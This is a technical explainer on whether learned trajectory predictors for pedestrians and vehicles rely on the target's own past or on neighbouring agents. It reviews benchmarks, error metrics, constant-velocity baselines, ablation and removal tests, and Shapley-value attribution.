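# Testing whether a trajectory predictor relies on the target's own past or on its neighbours' past

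## What a trajectory predictor receives, and why average error does not show what it uses

A trajectory predictor is a learned model that forecasts where a moving agent, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or car, will be over the next few seconds. It takes in recent positions and returns one or more possible future paths. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use these forecasts to plan their own movements, and crowd simulation and video surveillance use the same methods. The target is the agent whose path the model forecasts. A neighbour is any other agent in the scene, moving or parked, that the model receives as input. An agent's history is its observed positions, often with speeds, up to the moment of prediction.

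People adjust to each other when they walk and drive, so taking account of the neighbours should improve a forecast, and most published predictors have a component for this purpose. A trained model may not rely on that component, however. Benchmarks rank predictors largely by the average distance between the predicted and true paths, which is little help in working out which inputs the model used.

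### The task and the data

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, set out the task in a notation that covers most predictors. A scene holds n agents. The state of agent i at time t, written x_i(t), is a short list of numbers: a position, and often a velocity and an acceleration. The model receives the states of all n agents from time t − h up to time t, where h is the length of the history, and learns a probability distribution over the target's states up to Δt steps ahead:

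P( x_i(t+1), …, x_i(t+Δt) | x_1(t−h), …, x_1(t), …, x_n(t−h), …, x_n(t) )

The target's own history is one of the n histories to the right of the bar. Each person usually appears in only one training scene, so the model cannot learn individual habits. It has to learn how, in general, an agent's path depends on its own past and its neighbours' past.

Pedestrian predictors usually receive eight observed positions, 0.4 s apart (3.2 s in all), and forecast the next twelve (4.8 s). Vehicle settings vary more. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which the model receives one second of history at ten steps per second and forecasts the next eight seconds (80 steps).

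Several datasets recur in the literature. ETH-UCY combines two older collections of filmed pedestrians, with five scenes and 1,536 people. The Stanford Drone Dataset follows more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars around Stanford's campus. nuScenes contains about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Waymo Open Motion is much larger. Waymo reports 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, which its researchers selected for events such as merges and unprotected turns. INTERACTION consists of drone footage of roundabouts, intersections and merging lanes. Argoverse comes from cars in Miami and Pittsburgh, and Argoverse 2 from cars in six US cities. SportVU contains tracking data from NBA basketball, covering the ball and two teams of five players, who respond to one another almost constantly.

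| Dataset | History | Forecast | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.5 |
| Stanford Drone | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.5 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 |
| INTERACTION | 1 s | 3 s | 10 |
| Argoverse | 2 s | 3 s | 10 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 |

The INTERACTION row comes from *ILNet* (2025). The other rows come from the overviews in *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025). The two overviews give different history lengths for Stanford Drone, with Wang and colleagues giving 2.4 s, so anyone comparing two studies on that dataset should first check how much history each model received.

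### From histories to a forecast

Most predictors share three parts, in the account of Makansi and colleagues. A history encoder turns each agent's history into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length; call the target's vector F. An interaction encoder then takes the target's history together with that of one neighbour j and produces another vector, E_j, for the pair. It repeats this for every neighbour. Since scenes differ in how many neighbours they contain, the model has to combine these pair vectors into a single one of constant size, for example by averaging:

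Ē = Σ A_j E_j / Σ A_j

A_j is 1 if the model counts agent j as a neighbour (for example, because it is close enough) and 0 otherwise. Finally, a decoder takes F and Ē and generates one or more future paths.

Averaging is only one way to combine neighbours. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) classifies the alternatives. Some models lay a grid around the target and fill each cell with the presence, velocity or encoded history of any neighbour there. Others sum the neighbours' vectors, keep the largest value in each coordinate, or weight the neighbours by attention, usually with learned weights. The simplest option is to concatenate the vectors of the few nearest neighbours, which did about as well as the more elaborate methods in the paper's experiments. Later vehicle predictors have the same overall structure, though most of the components have changed.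 The models examined in *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) all consist of an encoder, an "interactor" and a decoder, in that order.

F reaches the decoder separately from Ē, so the model may not rely on Ē. Training adjusts the model to lower its error over the whole training set. If F alone is enough for good forecasts on nearly all of that set, learning to use Ē lowers that error only slightly. The presence of an interaction encoder in the diagram therefore doesn't show that the forecasts depend on it.

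Many predictors also receive a map. In the pedestrian model of Uhlemann and colleagues, the map consists of up to 100 short line segments from within 20 m of the target, marking features such as lanes and crosswalks. A separate encoder processes the segments and passes the result to the decoder, which also receives the encoded agents. The map complicates any test of whether a predictor relies on the neighbours, because the two inputs carry some of the same information. Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of a simple vehicle predictor with different inputs. Without a map, modelling the interactions between agents cut the error (minADE, defined below) from 2.63 m to 1.67 m. With a map, it cut the error only from 1.54 m to 1.36 m. A plausible reason is that part of what neighbouring cars contribute is information about where the lanes run, which the map already supplies.

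Predictors also differ in whether they forecast each target on its own (marginal) or forecast combinations of agents' paths (joint). *MotionLM* (2023) describes both tasks on the Waymo data. The marginal task requires six weighted paths per target, and the interactive task requires six weighted pairs of paths for two agents. When two cars approach the same crossing, a marginal predictor may give each car one path in which it goes first and one in which it yields, without ruling out that both go first. A joint predictor has to specify which paths occur together. But a marginal predictor may still receive the neighbours' histories, and Ettinger and colleagues note that many such models use an interaction component, so both kinds need to be tested for what they rely on.

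### How benchmarks measure error

The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position and the true one, averaged over all future steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. When a model returns several paths, benchmarks commonly score only the best of them: minADE is the lowest ADE among the paths and minFDE the lowest FDE. Suppose a model returns two paths over three future steps, with these distances from the truth in metres:

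| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Path B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The minADE is 0.3 m, from path A, and the minFDE is 0.2 m, from path B. Wang and colleagues define minADE slightly differently. They pick the path with the smallest endpoint error, here path B, and report its average error, which would make the minADE 0.4 m.

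Neither measure accounts for how much probability the model gave to the good path, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) does. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the density at the true endpoint was 0.5 per square metre, the NLL for that point is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a density of 0.05, the NLL is about 3.00, even if the two paths and their minADE are the same. Densities can exceed 1, which is why published tables contain negative NLL values.

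A model can score well on best-of-several measures even if the neighbours had no influence on its predictions, because a wide enough spread of paths will include one near the truth. Kothari and colleagues recommend scoring the best of 3 paths rather than the best of 20, since a model can achieve a low best-of-20 error by spreading its paths evenly whatever the input.

Errors from different datasets also aren't directly comparable. Jost and colleagues point out that nuScenes errors are for a six-second horizon, while Waymo errors are averages over several horizons.

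### When the neighbour decides the outcome

Kothari and colleagues describe a man who is walking in a straight line and changes direction because a child is about to cross his path. His own past motion suggests he will keep going straight, and only the child's past motion gives a reason for the turn. The child's current position alone would not be enough, because a pedestrian can follow someone directly ahead who is walking the same way but has to avoid someone in the same spot who is walking towards them.

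Ettinger and colleagues show a car that pulls out onto a street only after an oncoming car has slowed and turned off. If the waiting car is stationary for the full second of its history that the predictor receives, that history gives no information about when it will leave.

In many interactions, though, the target has already begun to react by the time of the forecast. A driver who is going to yield is often braking by then, so the target's own past reflects the neighbour's influence. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of vehicles in nuScenes whose paths were about to cross or merge, and checked at each moment whether a model's most likely forecast had the right vehicle going first. AgentFormer, a joint predictor built to model interactions, was right 74.0% of the time, while a model that simply extended each vehicle's current speed and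 heading was right 80.6%. The sample was only 41 pairs, but it is enough to show that a correct forecast of an interaction need not come from the neighbour's history.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose that in 95% of scenes the error is 0.30 m whether or not the model uses the neighbours. In the other 5%, the error is 1.20 m if the model ignores them and 0.60 m if it uses them.

Without neighbours: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1.20 = 0.345 m

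With neighbours: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315 m

The error has halved in every scene where a neighbour matters, which lowers the average by 3 cm. The average would fall by the same amount if a better history encoder cut the error by 3 cm in every scene without improving how the predictor handles interactions.

If anything, 5% is an overestimate. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searched four driving datasets for moments when vehicles had to speed up or brake to avoid a conflict. About 3% of scenarios contained an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% contained an interaction among more than two. Hugenholtz and colleagues counted pairs instead of scenarios and found that 351 of 16,756 pairs in nuScenes (2.1%) were safety-critical. For pedestrians, *Social NCE* (2020) similarly argues that straight-line paths often dilute evaluations of interaction modelling.

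Errors rise when easy scenes are excluded. When Jiang and colleagues tested MTR, a predictor that had topped the Waymo leaderboard, on only the most interactive segments, its minADE rose from 0.75 m to 0.92 m and its miss rate (the share of targets for which no forecast path came close enough) from 0.19 to 0.36. *Post-interactive Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that errors rise with interaction intensity, and that competing models differ more in strongly interactive scenes. Interactive subsets are therefore better for testing whether a model uses the neighbours' past, but high errors there do not show that it ignores them, since turning and braking are hard to forecast with any input.

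Even within interactive scenes, models with the same distance error can differ in how often they predict collisions. Kothari and colleagues compared interaction encoders on simulated crowds. Three encoders had identical errors, an ADE of 0.27 m and an FDE of 0.52 m, but their forecast paths ran into a neighbour's forecast path in 6.4%, 8.1% and 11.7% of scenes, respectively.

### Three questions behind one number

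Input reliance is how much a model's output, or its error, depends on a given input. Discussions of it tend to treat three questions as one, though they need different tests.

Whether any model could forecast better with the neighbours' histories than without them depends on the dataset. Where most agents stand still or move in straight lines, the histories may barely help, and Kothari and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn interactions from such scenes.

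To test whether a model uses the neighbours' past, researchers change or remove the neighbours and measure the change in the forecast or its error. Makansi and colleagues did this with Trajectron++, a widely used predictor. Removing all neighbours raised its minADE from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH-UCY and from 4.86 to 6.62 on SportVU, a basketball dataset. The SportVU result shows that the design can learn from neighbours. The ETH-UCY result is harder to interpret because a model may fail to learn an influence that exists, and Makansi and colleagues warn against concluding from a small contribution that there was no influence. A contribution near zero counts as a failure of the model only where other evidence shows that a neighbour mattered.

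Average error also doesn't show whether the model uses neighbours correctly, because improvements in some scenes can cancel out harm in others. In the arithmetic above, neighbours saved 3 cm on average. If they also added a little over 3 cm of error to each of the remaining 95% of scenes, the average would be about the same as if the model ignored neighbours. Jost and colleagues used Shapley values to assign each neighbour its share of the error in recent vehicle predictors. They found that a few neighbours improved the forecasts while many others made them worse, and that the two effects nearly cancelled.

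## Comparing the model with simpler ones that never see the input

The easiest way to test whether the neighbours' histories matter is to compare a predictor that receives them with one that does not. The simplest baseline is a constant-velocity forecast, which needs no training. For a closer comparison, researchers retrain the same network with an input left out, or with another one added, and compare the errors.

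### The constant-velocity forecast

A constant-velocity model takes the target's latest displacement, Δ = p(t) − p(t−1), where p is the target's position, and repeats it for every future step:

p(t+k) = p(t) + k·Δ

If a pedestrian moved 0.5 m in the last 0.4 s, the constant-velocity model puts them 6 m further along the same line after twelve 0.4 s steps. It uses the last two observed positions and ignores the neighbours, the map and the rest of the history.

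Extrapolating the acceleration as well as the velocity tends to make long forecasts worse. *SANDO* (2026), a paper on robot path planning, explains why. An error δv in the estimated velocity shifts the forecast by δv·t after t seconds, while an error δa in the estimated acceleration shifts it by ½·δa·t². At 4.8 s, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s shifts the forecast by 0.48 m, and an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² shifts it by 1.15 m. Acceleration is also harder than velocity to estimate from noisy positions.

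Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared this model with the neural predictors of the time on ETH-UCY. These are the mean errors over the five scenes for models that make a single forecast:

| Model | Input | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Target's last two positions | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
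| RED | Target's history | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM | Target's and neighbours' histories | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | Target's history | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Constant acceleration | Target's last three positions | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |

RED and SR-LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a history one step at a time, and both were then state of the art. Constant velocity also compared well with models that return 20 paths. Schöller and colleagues generated 20 paths from it by turning its direction by random angles with a standard deviation of 25°. The best of the 20 had an ADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for the generative network Social GAN and 0.54 m for SoPhie, another generative network. The comparison used its designers' most accurate version of Social GAN, which had no interaction component.

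The table alone is weak evidence about neighbours, because RED does not receive them and also did worse than constant velocity. RED's deficit also comes almost entirely from the Hotel scene, where its ADE was 0.47 m against 0.27 m for constant velocity. In each of the other four scenes, the two were within 2 cm of each other.

### The Hotel scene

Schöller and colleagues trained each network on four scenes and tested it on the fifth. In the dataset's coordinates, most people in the Hotel scene walk vertically, and most people in the other scenes walk horizontally. A network trained on the other four scenes became biased towards horizontal movement, even though it received no information about the surroundings.

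They confirmed this with a small feed-forward network (FF) and with RED. When FF received absolute positions, its ADE in Hotel was 1.59 m. Replacing positions with step-by-step displacements reduced the error to 0.45 m, and randomly rotating the training paths reduced it to 0.30 m. RED had the same error in all three cases. The constant velocity model does not have this problem because it is not trained on other scenes.

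A fault like this can make neighbours look more useful than they are. An earlier paper reported poor results for a recurrent network that was given no information about neighbours, and attributed them to the missing interactions. Schöller and colleagues suspect the network had mainly learned the typical direction of its training scenes, because it received absolute positions.

### Less history and more neighbours

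With displacements and rotations in place, Schöller and colleagues retrained both networks on different inputs:

| Input | FF, ADE | RED, ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Target's full history | 0.42 m | 0.41 m |
| Target's latest displacement only | 0.41 m | 0.40 m |
| Full history, plus the histories of the 12 nearest neighbours | 0.47 m | 0.45 m |
| Full history, plus the true futures of the 12 nearest neighbours | 0.44 m | 0.44 m |

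Shortening the history to any length, down to a single displacement, left the error about the same. Gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, were consistent with this. The latest displacement accounted for 68.2% of the total influence on FF's forecast and 80.3% on RED's, while the displacement before it accounted for only about 8% in each. The older displacements probably added little because the displacements in a history were strongly correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.91 to 1.0.

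The neighbours' histories raised the error by 4 to 5 cm. Using the neighbours' true futures did not give either network a lower ADE than its version without neighbours. This was a more generous test, because no real predictor could have the true futures, and they should at least help a network predict a path for the target that avoids the neighbours.

Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict or have little effect on most paths. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A third possibility is that the networks were too weak. FF had two hidden layers, of 60 and 30 units, and received the neighbours as a list of coordinates ordered by distance. RED's neighbour input was similarly simple. In one example, FF was given the future positions of a group of standing people and still forecast a path straight through them, so it failed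 to use relevant information in that scene. Larger versions of FF led to the same conclusions, but they also lacked a component for comparing the target with each neighbour.

### What a retraining test can and cannot show

A retraining test shows whether an input improves predictions with a particular dataset and training method, so it is well suited to deciding whether to collect that input or build a component for it.

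An ideal predictor never gets worse on average when it receives more information, because it can ignore whatever does not help. FF could have matched its earlier error of 0.42 m by giving the neighbours zero weight. Its error rose to 0.47 m because it learned poorly, probably by overfitting, since twelve neighbours with eight positions each add 192 numbers to the input and ETH-UCY is small. The rise does not show that the neighbours' histories contain nothing useful.

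Lower error is also ambiguous, because a weak network can gain from almost any helpful processing of the target's path. When a new interaction module improves such a network, some of the gain may have nothing to do with the neighbours. In a test in *Encore* (2026), a plain Transformer that did not model interactions received a short straight-line extrapolation of the target's own path as an extra input. The line came from positions the network already had, so it contained no new information, but the ADE on the ETH scene fell 27%, from 0.832 m to 0.605 m. Adding the same line to a stronger predictor, Reverberation, changed its ADE from 0.229 m to 0.237 m.

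The main limit of this test is that it compares two trained models without showing how either one uses its inputs. A network trained without one input learns to predict from the others. Suppose a driver is about to yield, and both the driver's braking and another car's approach indicate this. A model might rely entirely on the other car. If researchers retrain it without the other car, the new model learns to use the braking and the error stays the same, so the test doesn't show that the first model relied on the other car.

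In Uhlemann and colleagues' work on the pedestrian predictor Snapshot, a trained model depended heavily on older steps of the target's own past, although a model retrained without them did almost as well. The version trained on ten observed steps had an ADE of 0.567 m. When Uhlemann and colleagues gave that version fewer steps, its ADE rose to as much as 2.14 m, far worse than constant velocity at 0.793 m. A version trained on two steps reached about 0.62 m, so leaving out the eight older steps during training raised the error by only about 5 cm.

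*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) reports an earlier removal test, which also shortened the histories of trained models without retraining them. Five ETH-UCY predictors received one, two or eight observed steps, with the gaps filled by zeros or repeated values. For Trajectron++ and Social GAN, going from one step to two changed the ADE by less than 1 cm, and the full history was hardly any better, so these two models barely used the older steps. AgentFormer and Y-Net, which forecasts paths on an image-like map, had large errors with one step (1.94 m and 3.76 m) and improved sharply with two. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp explain that a single position gives no direction, and that these two models do not explicitly process velocities or displacements. Their failure with one step is therefore poor evidence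 that they needed a long history.

With one forecast per person, none of the five networks beat constant velocity, which had an ADE of 0.52 m. The best network, Trajectron++, had 0.555 m. Uhlemann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to people standing still, because the networks tended to forecast that they would move. Most pedestrians in ETH-UCY are moving, as *ACME* (2026) also points out, so the networks had few examples of standing. When a model loses to constant velocity for that reason, the loss is little evidence of how it treats neighbours.

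The constant-velocity model had an error of 0.52 m here, but Schöller and colleagues reported 0.39 m in 2019 on the same five scenes. One likely reason is that they also scored people who left the scene after as few as two future steps, and short forecasts have smaller errors. A baseline figure copied from another paper can therefore be off by more than the effect being studied.

Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. If designers choose the learning rate and network size for the full model and then delete its interaction module, the reduced model runs on settings chosen for a different network, which makes the module look more valuable than it is. A careless baseline also exaggerates the benefit. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) guards against this by testing three constant-velocity forecasts for vehicles, each estimating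 speed over a different stretch of the past. All three follow the lane's direction, so the predicted paths curve with the road. The learned model beat all of them at every horizon from 2 to 10 seconds.

Training results also vary by chance because networks start from random weights. In the experiments of Schöller and colleagues, the ADE varied across history lengths with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 mm, too little to explain the 4 to 5 cm that the neighbours' histories added to the error. Other predictors vary far more between runs.

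### Whether the pattern held in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks beat constant velocity on most benchmarks. Adding neighbours now usually lowers the error, though often by only a few centimetres.

*TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a best-of-20 ADE on ETH-UCY of 0.20 m for MoFlow, a recent generative network, and 0.47 m for constant velocity with sampled directions. The paper also tests networks on Stanford Drone after training them on the ETH-UCY scenes other than Zara2. There, constant velocity with sampling had a lower ADE (16.3 pixels) than MoFlow (17.3) and Trajectron++ (46.8), but a higher one than another network, EigenTrajectory (14.5). MoFlow's final error was still smaller than that of constant velocity, at 27.6 pixels against 31.8. In robot trials described in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a learned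 predictor was more accurate than constant velocity in eight of ten tests. One of its losses was in a dense crowd, where a model of interactions should have had the advantage.

For pedestrians in traffic, Snapshot provides a direct comparison of inputs on 126,996 test paths. Uhlemann and colleagues report these errors:

| Version of Snapshot | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| No other agents | 0.583 m | 1.286 m |
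| Nearest agents | 0.565 m | 1.246 m |
| Agents with the highest collision risk | 0.548 m | 1.196 m |
| Nearest agents, no map | 0.647 m | 1.444 m |

Neighbours help here, unlike in 2019, but the map helps more than four times as much as the nearest agents. Choosing agents by collision risk, which brings in fast vehicles from further away, nearly doubles the benefit, from 1.8 cm to 3.5 cm. How much neighbours help in such a test therefore depends on which ones the model receives. Snapshot has 140,000 parameters, so even a small network can make some use of neighbours. It was trained on far more data than ETH-UCY offers, which may be why it benefited from them when FF and RED did not.

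At least one gain is much larger. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) reports that adding a component that identifies who is walking with whom cut the ADE on the ETH scene by about half. Group membership could plausibly help prediction, since companions keep together. But ETH is also the scene where a straight line made from the target's own history cut the error of the Transformer in *Encore* by 27%, so a large drop there may not come from the neighbours.

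Many recent papers remove a module without fully removing the neighbours. *Social-Mamba* (2026) tests its predictor on NBA basketball, where dropping two of its interaction modules raised the best-of-20 ADE only from 0.719 m to 0.735 m. However, a later stage still passed information between all the players, so the 1.6 cm difference measures what the two modules add to that stage, not what the other players contribute. Summing the modules' outputs instead of combining them with learned weights raised the error more than dropping both modules did, to 0.744 m. *ObsBridge* (2026) added attention to other pedestrians and a second component in the same step. Errors fell on all five test splits, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two additions.

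Average error can also miss part of the benefit of modelling interactions. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) reports that removing its interaction module made very poor sampled paths more common on ETH. A best-of-20 score leaves out such paths, but a robot that plans around every sample would have to allow for them.

For vehicles, the evidence that other inputs matter is stronger. In the Waymo comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, modelling interactions cut the error substantially without a map and modestly with one. *ProgD* (2025) reports a similar ordering on Argoverse 2, where performance fell when the model lost its links between agents and fell further when it lost the links between agents and lanes. The finding that pedestrian predictors can do without older history may not carry over to vehicles. In *HiMAP* (2026), a vehicle predictor limited to the current state and the map did poorly on Argoverse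 2. That predictor had less history than one that keeps the two latest displacements, so the result leaves open how much history a vehicle predictor needs.

The most careful vehicle comparison gives a less favourable picture of learned interactions. Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, built one joint predictor and varied only the links between agents. A link from A to B means that the forecast for B depends on A. One version had no links and treated all agents as independent. Another learned from the data which links to make. Others learned them from a rule, such as linking two agents if their paths would have crossed had neither slowed down for the other. Each version went through five training runs. The table gives the mean joint minADE in metres, which requires one set of forecasts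 to fit every agent in the scene, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Dataset | No links | Links learned from data | Links from hypothetical crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 2.21 ± 0.05 | 4.48 ± 4.56 | 2.18 ± 0.02 |
| INTERACTION | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| nuScenes | 4.43 ± 0.11 | 5.48 ± 2.16 | 4.28 ± 0.09 |
| rounD, location 0 | 6.33 ± 0.43 | 7.23 ± 2.54 | 5.67 ± 0.30 |
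| rounD, location 1 | 3.59 ± 0.23 | 4.30 ± 1.96 | 3.54 ± 0.24 |
| rounD, location 2 | 3.37 ± 0.13 | 3.44 ± 0.34 | 3.56 ± 0.13 |

The version with learned links had a higher mean error than the version without links in every row, even though a joint measure should favour models that connect the agents. On Argoverse, however, four ordinary runs at about 2.2 m and one failed run at about 13.6 m would produce exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. If that happened, learned links mostly made training unreliable, and a researcher with a single run would probably have seen no difference. On INTERACTION, the gap of 0.08 m is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

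Links from a rule did better. On nuScenes, hypothetical crossings reduced the error by 0.15 m, a little over twice the standard error. They reduced it most at location 0 of rounD, a dataset of roundabouts, where the models had only 971 training examples, compared with more than 11,000 at each of the other two locations. This suggests that the neighbours carried usable information that the network could not learn from so little data without the rule. Even at location 0, though, whether the links helped depends on the measure, because the negative log-likelihood favoured the version without them (−52.8 against −3.8).

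Mészáros and colleagues also reversed the direction of every link, so that the forecast for the agent who went first now depended on the agent who went second. On nuScenes the error rose only from 4.28 m to 4.31 m. Both directions are valid ways to factor a joint probability, since P(A, B) = P(A)·P(B | A) = P(B)·P(A | B). The model could therefore benefit from knowing which agents' paths were connected without learning which agent was reacting to the other.

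## Measuring what a single prediction depends on

A removal test runs the same trained model on one scene with and without a neighbour's history. Only the input changes, so any difference between the two predictions reflects how that model treats that neighbour.

The result depends on what the researcher compares and on what the model receives in place of the missing history. If several inputs carry the same information, the researcher also needs a rule for dividing the effect among them, usually the Shapley value from game theory.

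### A change in the forecast or a change in the error

The simplest measure compares the two forecasts directly, which works on live data because it doesn't require knowing what happened next. It can be the shift in the predicted endpoint, the change in the probability of a turn, or the distance between the old and new paths. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) measured distance after altering the internal representation of Wayformer, a vehicle predictor. The distance was the minADE, the average distance between the original model's most probable path and the closest of the new paths. Encoding and reconstructing the representation with a second network, with no deliberate change, moved the forecast by 0.26 m on average, compared with the model's average error of 1.35 m against the true path. A deliberate change therefore has to move the forecast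 by clearly more than 0.26 m to count as an effect.

minADE ignores probabilities, so it can miss a change in the forecast. For example, removing a neighbour may shift most of the probability from a path in which a car yields to one in which it goes first. If both paths stay in the set, the minADE between the old and new forecasts is zero.

The alternative is to compare errors, which requires recorded data because the true future must be known. Makansi and colleagues chose to compare errors because they wanted to know which inputs help a model perform well. They also mention an earlier proposal to explain a third quantity, the model's uncertainty about its forecast.

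An input can change a forecast without changing its error. If the forecast ends 1 m to the left of the true endpoint with a neighbour present and 1 m to the right without it, the neighbour has moved the forecast endpoint by 2 m, but the error is 1 m in both cases. The model relies heavily on that neighbour but is no more accurate for it. A change in the forecast is therefore more direct evidence that a model uses an input, while a change in the error shows whether using it improves accuracy.

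An input's measured contribution also depends on the choice of error. Makansi and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood for predictors that output probabilities, and minADE for PECNet, which only outputs a set of paths. Jost and colleagues also mainly used the negative log-likelihood, since it reflects every path and its probability. Contributions to the two errors have different units, so their sizes can't be compared between models scored with different errors.

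### What stands in for a removed input

After a history has gone, the model still needs an input it can process. There are five common replacements:

| Replacement | What it assumes | Unfamiliar scene it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from neighbour to target | The neighbour affects the forecast only through that link | Others brake or swerve for someone who is no longer there |
| Mark the neighbour as invalid | The model fully ignores invalid entries | As above |
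| Motionless history | Standing still is a neutral starting point | A car stands in the middle of a moving lane |
| Random agent from another time or scene | A typical agent is a fair comparison | An agent walks through the target or drives through a wall |
| Draw that fits the inputs that remain | Someone has a good model of which histories occur together | Few, if that model is good |

Makansi and colleagues argue that dropping an agent should ideally have the same effect as if the agent had never been in the scene. They therefore cut the link to neighbour j by setting A_j to 0 in the formula that averages the neighbours' vectors, which removes j from both sums. If j was the only neighbour, both sums become zero, and the software needs a fixed rule for that case, such as returning a vector of zeros.

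When a model averages over neighbours, cutting the link to one neighbour also increases the weight of the others. Suppose neighbour A contributes 1 to some coordinate and neighbour B contributes 0. The average is 0.5 with both and 1.0 without B. The forecast may change a lot, even though B's movement did not affect it, because B's presence had halved A's weight.

In predictors where agents exchange information over several layers, cutting the direct link from neighbour A to the target may not be enough, because A's history can still reach the target through neighbour B. The researcher then has to remove A from the input. Many predictors have a fixed number of places for agents and fill the empty ones with dummy agents flagged as "invalid", so the researcher can remove A by flagging it as invalid and replacing its coordinates with the filler values. This fails if some layer ignores the flag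 and reads the filler coordinates as real. If the filler is zero and the coordinates are centred on the target, that layer then places the "removed" neighbour at the target's position. This is easy to check by changing the filler values and confirming that the forecast stays the same.

The model needs a target to forecast, so Makansi and colleagues kept the target but replaced its history with that of an agent standing still. They rejected zeros and dataset averages, two common choices elsewhere, because these values still carry a signal. In an image, for example, they appear as black or grey pixels.

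A motionless history also gives the model information, since it may reasonably forecast that a standing person will keep standing. If the person actually walks on at 1.3 m/s, that forecast has an ADE of about 3.4 m over 4.8 s, so the measured contribution of the target's past is large mostly because the person walks fast. If the person really was standing still, the replacement is identical to the original history, so the measured contribution is exactly zero, even if the model used that history to forecast correctly that the person would stay put.

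Removing a neighbour compares its effect with having nobody there, while replacing it with a random agent compares it with a typical neighbour. If a model predicts that the target will slow down whenever anyone is nearby, removing a neighbour reveals this effect but swapping in another nearby agent doesn't. Makansi and colleagues decided against random agents because they also carry a signal and require many more model runs. They did use them as a check, replacing players with players from other basketball games, and reached the same conclusions. The check matters because an earlier theoretical argument, which they cite, holds that randomising an input is the right way to measure the strength of a causal influence, and that excluding it can mislead. However, the check covers only one model and only the dataset in which neighbours matter most.

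### The Shapley value

Removing one input at a time gives misleading results when inputs overlap. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's payoff among its members avoids this by testing each input in the company of every possible subset of the others. In the language of game theory, the inputs are the players. Let N be the set of all n players, S any subset of them, and v(S) the error (or other chosen quantity) when the model receives the inputs in S and replacements for the rest. The Shapley value of input i is

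φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An equivalent description is therefore simpler: line up the inputs in every possible order, add them one by one, record how much v changes when i joins, and average over the orders.

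The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between having all the inputs and having none.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs get the same value if swapping one for the other never changes v.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two measures, each input's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those measures.

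The ADE of a single forecast path is the average of the errors at each future step, so by linearity a researcher can compute a neighbour's value at each step and see when in the forecast that neighbour matters. This does not work for minADE, because the best path may differ between subsets of inputs.

The axioms apply to v, which includes the replacement, rather than directly to the model. An input that the model never uses can therefore get a nonzero value, depending on the replacement.

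### Which sign means "helpful"

If v is an error, a helpful input lowers it and gets a negative value. Jost and colleagues accordingly call an agent helpful if its value is below zero. Makansi and colleagues also define v through the error and use the same formula, but they describe positive values as helpful, so the contributions they report must have the opposite sign from the formula. The sign matters because they then pick out the neighbour with the largest value in each scene, which would be the most harmful neighbour if the sign were not changed. Their table of errors with and without neighbours instead uses negative values to show a benefit, and lists the benefit of neighbours in basketball as −1.76.

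When a paper is unclear about which sign means "helpful", readers can usually tell from the sign of the contribution from the target's own past, which nearly always helps by a wide margin. In the rest of this section, contributions are reductions in error, so positive means helpful. When v is a feature of the forecast, such as its sideways position, the sign only gives the direction in which the input shifts that feature.

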